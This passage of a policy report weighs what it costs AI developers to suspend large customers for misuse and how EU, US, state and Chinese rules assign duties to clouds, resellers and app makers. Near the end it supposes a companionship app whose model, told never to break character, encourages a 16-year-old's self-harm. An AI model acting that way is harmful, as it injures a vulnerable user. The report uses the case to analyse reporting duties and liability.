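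The change also affected Anthropic. When Bedrock had Claude but not GPT, AWS would have lost much of its appeal to AI customers if it had fallen out with Anthropic. Now it could offer them GPT instead.

### What a suspension would cost

A hypothetical developer has revenue of $10 billion a year, and one customer, a popular app, supplies 12% of it, or $1.2 billion. The developer finds a serious breach of its rules and cuts the app off. Some of the app's users then subscribe to the developer's own product or switch to another app that uses the same model, which brings back 40% of that $1.2 billion. The developer loses the other 60%, or $720 million a year.

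The result depends heavily on what the app's users do next and on how much the developer cuts off.

| Situation | Calculation | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| The original example | $1.2 billion × 60% | $720 million a year |
| The app switches to a rival model, and only 10% of the spending returns | $1.2 billion × 90% | $1.08 billion a year |
| Rivals are much worse, and 70% returns | $1.2 billion × 30% | $360 million a year |
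| The developer withdraws only one model, which accounts for a tenth of the app's spending | $120 million × 60% | $72 million a year |
| The developer suspends everything for two weeks | $46 million × 60% | $28 million |

A large customer's leverage over a developer depends most on whether it can use rival suppliers. An app that already offers several developers' models can remove one, and many of its users will pick another. Sacra notes that companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as new models come out. Cursor and GitHub Copilot let users choose among several developers' models, so neither would have to close if it lost Claude.

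A long contract can raise or lower the cost of suspending a customer. If the customer had promised to spend $1.2 billion a year for three more years and the suspension ended that commitment, the developer would lose about $2.2 billion. If the contract still required a customer in breach to pay its minimum, the developer would lose much less, though it might have to sue to get the money. A commitment also stops the customer from leaving in protest at a warning. Without one, even a mild sanction could drive the customer away. A 10% chance of losing the app for good over a two-week suspension would add about $72 million to the expected cost in the first year alone.

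The developer also saves the cost of serving the customer. By Kahn's figures, Anthropic spent about 15 cents on serving customers for every dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026. At that rate, losing the $720 million in revenue would reduce profit by a little over $610 million. The loss could be much smaller when computing is scarce. Anthropic bought $5 billion of expensive short-term capacity in the third quarter, and a developer in that position could give the suspended app's capacity to someone else and lose very little. If demand were weak, the developer would still have to pay for the idle machines.

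Growth also helps a developer recover from suspending a large customer. Anthropic's revenue rose 47% between the second and third quarters of 2026. A developer growing that fast would make up the 7.2% loss in the example in less than three weeks. However, Anthropic expects its growth to slow, and the revenue lost to each suspension will then take longer to replace.

Suppose ignoring the breach creates a 5% chance of a scandal that costs the developer $5 billion. The expected loss is $250 million, so a developer that cared only about money would rather take the risk than lose $720 million. It would still give up $72 million to withdraw the one misused model, if that was enough to stop the misuse. A developer that can target its sanctions narrowly is therefore more likely to use them. This calculation leaves out the harm to everyone else, and preventing that harm is the main reason for the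 rules.

### Windsurf and Cursor

In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of the direct access to Claude that Windsurf, a well-known coding app, had been using, though not for misuse. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said that Anthropic had given less than five days' notice and that Windsurf had wanted to pay for the full capacity. The press had reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said at a TechCrunch event that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic was short of computing capacity and wanted to keep it for lasting partners.

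Windsurf bought some Claude capacity from other suppliers, and its users could connect their own Anthropic accounts, so some of the spending came back to Anthropic, as in the invented example. OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf fell through in July, and the AI company Cognition bought it instead. Cognition then announced that Windsurf again had full access to Claude. Having an owner other than OpenAI was enough to restore access, and Windsurf didn't have to change anything about its product's safety.

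The episode shows that Anthropic can act against an app within days, and that a cut-off can damage an app that has done nothing wrong. It is a weak test of whether Anthropic would give up a lot of money. Cognition put Windsurf's revenue at $82 million a year. Even if Windsurf had spent all of that on Claude, that would have been less than 2% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue.

Anthropic also ended OpenAI's own access to Claude that summer, *WIRED* reported. Anthropic said OpenAI's staff had broken its terms, which forbid using Claude to build competing products. OpenAI replied that testing rivals' models was standard industry practice. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests. Anthropic penalized OpenAI for breaking a rule, but that rule protects Anthropic's business.

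Cursor is a harder case because it is bigger and its owner has more to offer Anthropic. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, bought Cursor in 2026. By Kaplan's reasoning about OpenAI, Anthropic should be reluctant to sell Claude to an app owned by a rival. But according to Dina, Anthropic also has agreements with xAI for computing capacity worth up to $84.5 billion through 2029, so cutting off Cursor would antagonise a major supplier.

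It is unclear how much the sale changed the terms on which Anthropic and OpenAI supply Cursor. Cursor has been preparing to depend less on both, since it built its Composer 2.5 model on Moonshot's published Kimi K2.5. If Anthropic kept selling to Cursor, that would suggest that it sets aside its objection to supplying rivals when enough money is involved. It wouldn't show that Anthropic would overlook dangerous use, which carries different risks.

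Customers can also leave before a developer sanctions them if it starts competing with them. The legal software company Spellbook moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic started selling a competing legal product, Forbes reported in November 2026. The software firm with the contract-checking app would face the same choice. It might also suspect that any sanction from Anthropic was really an attempt to take its customers, and Anthropic would find that hard to disprove if it kept its evidence private.

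### Has a large customer lost access for misuse?

There seems to be no public case of a model developer suspending one of its largest acknowledged customers for unsafe use. FoloToy, the maker of the talking bear, was tiny by comparison. Alibaba's alleged use of Claude was enormous, but Anthropic says it came through fake accounts, so Anthropic wasn't punishing a company it had agreed to serve. The closest parallel is Microsoft disabling services for Israel's defence ministry, but Microsoft did so as a cloud company, after newspapers had published the evidence.

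Anthropic's amended prospectus shows that customers the company identified as breaking its usage policies or commercial terms generated 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). That is between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion, at least as much as an average top-five customer brought in.

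The $2 billion includes revenue from customers that breached commercial terms, such as by reselling access without authorisation. It would also include payments from a customer that Anthropic took six months to catch. The figure therefore doesn't mean that Anthropic knowingly earned $2 billion from dangerous use. But Anthropic also warned investors that stricter enforcement could reduce its future revenue and growth, which makes most sense if some of these customers, or others like them, still had access. Anthropic did not estimate how much revenue it might lose or when.

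The total may also be too low, because it covers only customers Anthropic identified, and Anthropic relies on AWS to notice misuse in most Claude traffic on Bedrock. The range also doesn't show whether the money came from a few large companies or a million small accounts. If it came from small accounts, Anthropic could afford to ban them one by one but would have trouble finding them.

Large customers have more visibly succeeded in changing the rules than in escaping punishment. After Anthropic required 30-day data retention for Fable 5, Microsoft and other companies restricted their staff's use of the model, CX Today reported. Mowshowitz lists retention among the likely reasons for Anthropic's weaker growth that quarter. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which let customers keep the data themselves, was partly a concession to such companies. Anthropic made the concession openly, but a small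 customer acting alone could hardly have obtained it.

### Why the worry may be overstated

Developers sometimes turn down revenue. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) announced an ownership rule that was expected to cost the company the equivalent of at least 2% of its 2025 revenue, and Anthropic later refused the Pentagon's terms. But both decisions applied to whole categories of customer or use. Anthropic also announced them publicly and so earned some credit with other customers and parts of the public, which a developer would not get for quietly suspending a profitable app.

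Large customers also have more to lose from misuse than small ones. A bank that let its staff use Claude for fraud would have to answer to regulators and shareholders, and it already employs people to catch staff who commit fraud. A two-person reseller, by contrast, can close and reopen under another name. Most of the serious cases in the public record involve people who used stolen keys, fake accounts or other means to hide from the developer, and hiding is difficult for a company that negotiates a billion-dollar contract.

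This argument works better for a bank than for a large app or a model router. A bank's users are its employees, whom it can identify and dismiss. An app with ten million users may know only their email addresses, and its reputation depends partly on not getting in their way. If the largest customers are coding apps, as investors guessed, the argument is weaker for them.

Large customers also depend on the developer. An app that loses Claude may lose users who came for it, and has to retest its product with another model. Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic would lose value if they drove its customers away. Microsoft disclosed in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion of contracted future commercial revenue, so ruining OpenAI would put much of that revenue at risk. When ending the relationship would hurt both sides, they have a strong reason to fix a problem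 without doing so.

Resolving a violation privately with a large customer is good for safety if the problem gets fixed. After a call from the developer, a large app might add user identifiers, remove the worst users and delay a risky feature. That would be better than a suspension that sent all its users to a less careful supplier. But two companies that want to keep doing business might also agree that the problem was less serious than it looked.

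### What nobody outside can see

If a developer warns a large customer, gives it three months to improve and then lets the matter drop, the public sees nothing, just as it would if the customer had never broken the rules. The absence of a public sanction is therefore poor evidence of either good behaviour or favouritism.

The prospectus discloses more than developers usually do, but it was written for investors. American accounting rules require a company to disclose when one customer supplies at least 10% of its revenue. They don't require the company to name that customer or disclose that it has had four warnings.

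Developers have some reason to handle enforcement privately. A company under investigation may be innocent, and publishing every warning would harm it and could alert the people responsible for the breach. Developers could avoid both problems by publishing only totals. Anthropic, for example, could report how many of its hundred largest customers it had warned, restricted or suspended in a year and how long each step took, along with the same figures for a sample of small customers accused of similar breaches. If small customers typically lost access within a week and large ones after three months, readers could ask whether the large customers had cooperated more or had been given extra time because they paid more.

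## What does the law require of clouds, resellers and app makers?

Contracts set most of the rules on misuse, and the companies that wrote them decide how strictly to enforce them. Governments have begun to add legal duties, most extensively in the European Union's AI Act. Most of these laws apply either to the company that trained a model or to the one that sells a finished product. A cloud platform or router in between often has no clear duty.

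### Who counts as what under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act assigns duties by role. Anthropic is the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can do many different tasks, because it develops Claude and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The software firm that builds Claude into its contract-checking app is the provider of an AI system. The freight company, which uses the app at work, is a deployer.

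| Company | Likely role | Where the fit is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Provider of a general-purpose model | Little doubt |
| AWS, selling Claude on Bedrock | No clear role | It passes on a model, but the Act defines distributors as passing on systems |
| A router | No clear role, or provider of a system if it adds its own chat page | It might sell another company's model under its own brand |
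| The software firm | Provider of an AI system | It could become a model provider by modifying Claude heavily |
| The freight company | Deployer | It could become the provider of a high-risk system by using the app to screen job applicants |

The EU AI Act's importer and distributor roles apply to AI systems. According to the Act's preamble, a model becomes a system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. Claude on Bedrock has no user interface until a customer builds one, so AWS doesn't seem to be an importer or distributor. AWS doesn't look like the model's provider either, because it sells Claude under Anthropic's name. Calling AWS a distributor would change little for now, because the checks distributors must make apply only to high-risk systems.

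A reseller that puts its own brand on somebody else's model is harder to classify. Under the Act, a company that rebrands a high-risk system takes over the provider's duties, but there is no matching rule for models. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* cover a related case. A company that builds a model into a product and sells it in the EU counts as the model's provider if the developer has clearly ruled out the model's use there.

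Modifying a model can also make a company its provider, if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Regulators decide this case by case, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). They generally presume a change is significant if it took more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. The company's duties then cover only the modification, according to *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (Orrick, 2025), and the original provider may still have its own duties.

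Someone who modifies a model often can't know how much computing the original took. The guidelines set fixed thresholds for such cases, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. The threshold for the most capable models is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24.

An app maker is very unlikely to reach that threshold. Suppose the software firm fine-tunes a model with 100 billion parameters on 50 million tokens of contracts. That takes about 3 × 10^19 operations, using the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, which is roughly 1/110,000 of the threshold. Yet even a small amount of fine-tuning can weaken a model's trained refusals. Regulators could still treat such a change as significant, since the threshold is only an indication, but the firm would have little reason to expect that.

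### Information travels down the chain more easily than up

Model providers must give information to companies that intend to build on their models, according to the European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. An annex to the AI Act lists the required information, including the model's intended tasks, its usage policy, the size of input it accepts, what a customer needs to integrate it, and the kind of data used to develop it. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, under which they should answer requests for further information within 14 days, except in unusual circumstances.

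This helps the software firm choose and test a model, but it doesn't help Anthropic find out who the firm is. If the firm buys Claude through Bedrock or a router, the Act doesn't require anyone to tell Anthropic what the firm has built or to attach end-user identifiers.

Providers of the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk, must also assess and reduce that risk. They have to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Code sets deadlines that run from the day the developer learns its model was involved:

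| Incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of the weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to someone's health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Under the Code, developers should also monitor their models after release, look for incidents in places such as news reports, and tell app makers and users how to report problems. These channels matter most on platforms where the developer can't see the prompts. But the Act doesn't require app makers to pass on complaints about systems outside the high-risk category.

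The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for model providers since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate their models, restrict access to the EU market and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Fable 5, released in June 2026, does not qualify for this extension. National authorities supervise most apps, but the AI Office supervises those whose maker also provides the model, such as ChatGPT.

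The EU has postponed the Act's strictest duties, which cover high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Rules for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and some toys, from 2 August 2028.

Under the postponed duties, more information would move up the chain. A deployer that discovers a serious incident will have to tell the system's provider, which will have to tell the authorities. The provider will also need a written agreement with companies that supply services for its system, covering the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Those companies could include AWS. These duties probably won't apply to the contract-checking app, because it is unlikely to qualify as high-risk.

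### American identity checks and remote access

The United States has no federal law that divides duties in this way. The closest equivalent for intermediaries is a rule that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed in January 2024. It would require American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identities of foreign customers, much as banks do.

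The proposed checks would extend to a customer's beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own it, according to Blank Rome's *US Department of Commerce Publishes Proposed Rule*. Cloud companies would also have to report foreign customers who train large AI models that could be used for malicious cyber activity. Ownership records like these would help Anthropic apply its ban on Chinese-controlled companies.

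The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* was still unfinished in March 2025. It was based on two presidential orders, according to Akin's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*. President Trump revoked the AI order in January 2025. The order on malicious cyber activity dates from the end of his first term.

Even a final rule might not cover hosted models. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* says the rule would cover computing on which customers can run software "that is not predefined". AWS might therefore have to identify a customer who rents a server, because that customer can run any program on it, but not one who sends prompts to Claude on Bedrock, because someone else chose that software. It is less clear whether the rule would apply to an AI agent that comes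 with a machine on which to run its own code.

BIS has imposed a narrower duty through chip exports. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* describes a 2026 rule that attaches conditions to some export licences. Companies that receive the chips face restrictions on renting them remotely to users in China, Russia and six other places, or to users whose ultimate parent company is headquartered there. The rule reaches some foreign clouds, but it too concerns rented computing.

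Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS a broader power to require licences for remote access to controlled technology. BIS hasn't traditionally treated cloud services as exports, so the House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, Latham & Watkins reported, and was still moving through Congress at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026).

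The bill mainly targets the renting of advanced chips by Chinese companies. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly even for that purpose. To restrict access to Claude, BIS would have to make the model itself a controlled item. A January 2025 rule controlled the weights of some models, but the Trump administration doesn't enforce it.

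The government acted without the bill in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the order treated use of a model through an API as a controlled release. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had taken the opposite view of remote access to software. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

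An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog concludes that neither export controls nor the government's sanctions powers directly support the order. The government has used sanctions law to restrict some cloud services sold to Russia, but that law exempts "informational materials", and a developer could argue that the exemption covers a model's answers.

DW reported that the order applied only to Anthropic but affected customers on every platform, and that the government lifted it after Anthropic made security commitments. So officials can control what AWS sells by pressuring one developer, without any rule for clouds. A federal framework for frontier models followed, but the administration hadn't published it by mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that even the list of models it covers was unclear.

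### Could existing powers reach resellers?

Two bills in Congress concern the copying of American models. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would create a public list of companies that copy them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it without objection (何, 2026, *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*). *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass it in mid-November. A newer bipartisan bill, reported in October, would have the federal standards agency NIST write guidance on defending against copying (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). This bill would help developers but would not create a clear duty for routers.

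Critics of the first bill object that it relies heavily on breaches of terms of service, which companies write themselves and can change at any time. Under that definition, the government might list a reseller for selling access that OpenAI hadn't approved. The critics want the definition to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction of a model's abilities. It would still cover a reseller that runs thousands of fake accounts for a Chinese laboratory, but not one that unknowingly serves a customer who is copying a model. The narrower definition seems better, especially since training one model on another's answers is often legitimate. OpenAI sells tools for doing so, according to CNAS (2026).

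Feldman, Ibrahim Dagher and Kevin Xiao argue in Lawfare that the US government already has the tools to act against resellers. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* describes how the government could use several existing powers against copying. It could first put the Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations. It could then use emergency economic powers to sanction individuals, including people who run the proxy services that supply fraudulent accounts. Full sanctions on the laboratories would be a last resort.

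Of these, sanctions on resellers would affect intermediaries most. Americans generally can't do business with a sanctioned person, so AWS, OpenAI and an American router would all have to keep a sanctioned reseller off their services. Congress wouldn't need to pass a law about AI. An Entity List entry is weaker because, if API access isn't an export, as BIS long maintained for remote software, a listed laboratory could still pay to use a hosted model without breaking export law.

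The right people would be hard to find because many resellers hide their identities, and a sanctioned one can reopen under another name. Criminal law has similar limits. Using a stolen key looks like unauthorised access to a computer, but a reseller who pays for an account and breaks its terms may only have broken a contract. Prosecutors would also struggle to enforce charges against people in China, according to Just Security. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of October, the government had not put any company on the Entity List over model copying.

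### State laws

California's law on frontier developers, in effect since January 2026, covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations. The largest must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and all of them must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. A similar New York law, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline. Amazon and Google may be covered for models they train themselves, but selling Claude doesn't make either company its developer.

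California and New York also have companion chatbot laws, which apply to whoever offers the chatbot to the public. California requires these operators to have a plan for conversations about suicide and self-harm. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. New York also requires a plan and regular reminders. These laws cover a developer that offers a companion app itself, but probably not one that only supplies the model to another company.

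| American measure | Status | Does it reach intermediaries? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer identification rule | Proposed in 2024; unfinished in March 2025 | Clouds and their foreign resellers, but perhaps not for hosted models |
| Remote Access Security Act | Passed the House in January 2026; still in Congress in July | Clouds, for controlled technology |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Approved in committee; not law by mid-November 2026 | Perhaps resellers that help copiers |
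| Frontier developer laws | California's in force; New York's from January 2027 | No |
| Companion chatbot laws | In force in California and New York | App makers, but probably not clouds or routers |

### China's draft export controls

China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026. Their scope differs from that of the American order of June. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would cover deploying restricted models abroad, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source releases is exempt. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

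Suppose Alibaba has an unpublished model on the restricted list. It could run the model on servers in China and sell access to customers in Germany without a licence, but it would need a licence to install the model in a Frankfurt data centre or give it to AWS to run on Bedrock. AWS could keep offering versions of Qwen whose weights Alibaba has already published.

The draft therefore favours the route that gives a Chinese developer the most control. It may also put off foreign businesses that don't want to send their data to China. The draft is mainly about where a model is located, whereas the American order dealt mainly with who could use one.

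### When an app harms a user

Suppose a small company in Dublin sells a companionship app that runs Claude Opus 4.8 on Amazon Bedrock. Over several weeks, a 16-year-old user talks to the app about hurting herself. It should direct her to support, but the company has instructed it in the system prompt never to break character, and it encourages her to hurt herself instead. She ends up in hospital with serious injuries. Her parents find the conversations on her phone and complain to the company.

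If the family lives in Lyon, the app company learns of the incident first but has no duty to report it under the AI Act, because a companion app isn't normally a high-risk system. General EU product safety rules require manufacturers to report accidents that seriously harm someone's health, but it is unsettled whether they cover a stand-alone app. AWS has no reporting duty under the Act either. Anthropic has one, assuming Opus 4.8 counts as a model with systemic risk, but it never received the conversations, and the Code's 15-day reporting period starts only when it learns that Claude was involved.

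The Dublin company has the clearest duty to act. The AI Act bans systems that exploit age-related vulnerabilities and cause significant harm, even if the harm is unintended. National authorities could order the company to fix or withdraw the app. The Commission could demand changes from Anthropic if the model itself were at fault, but the system prompt seems to be the larger problem here.

The family's claim for compensation depends partly on timing. New EU liability rules treat software as a product and make its manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defect, even if the manufacturer wasn't negligent. They cover products put on the market after 9 December 2026, so an app launched last spring would fall under older national laws unless the company had since substantially modified it.

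Under the new rules, the maker of a defective component can also be liable. The family could argue that Claude was a component of the app, and perhaps that Bedrock was too, since the app couldn't work without it. They would still have to show that the part each company supplied was defective.

If the family lived in San Diego, California's companion chatbot law would require the Dublin company to have a plan for conversations like these and to follow the rules for minors. If it didn't, the family could sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The company wouldn't have to report this case individually, although yearly reports to the state begin in July 2027. Anthropic wouldn't have to report it either, because California's definition of a critical safety incident covers loss of control of a model, theft of its weights, and much larger disasters.

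The family could also sue under ordinary negligence and product liability law. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother's claims over her son's death proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI and Google, which she accused of supplying part of the product. The parties later settled, so the case didn't establish when a supplier is liable. AWS might invoke a federal law that protects internet companies from liability for other people's content, but courts haven't settled whether a model's answers count as such content.

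| | User in the EU | User in California |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Anthropic, once it knows; perhaps the app maker under product safety rules | Nobody has to report this single case |
| Who must act | The app maker; Anthropic if the model itself is at fault | The app maker |
| Who may be liable | The app maker; possibly Anthropic or AWS for a defective component | The app maker; possibly Anthropic; AWS is less likely |

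Under its contract, Anthropic could pass its costs back to the Dublin company. Proving any of these claims would depend on records of the conversations. AWS stores no prompts for Opus 4.8, so the only copies may be on the girl's phone and in the app maker's logs. The new liability rules will let European courts order companies to disclose evidence, and presume a defect if a company refuses, but a company can't disclose conversations it never kept.
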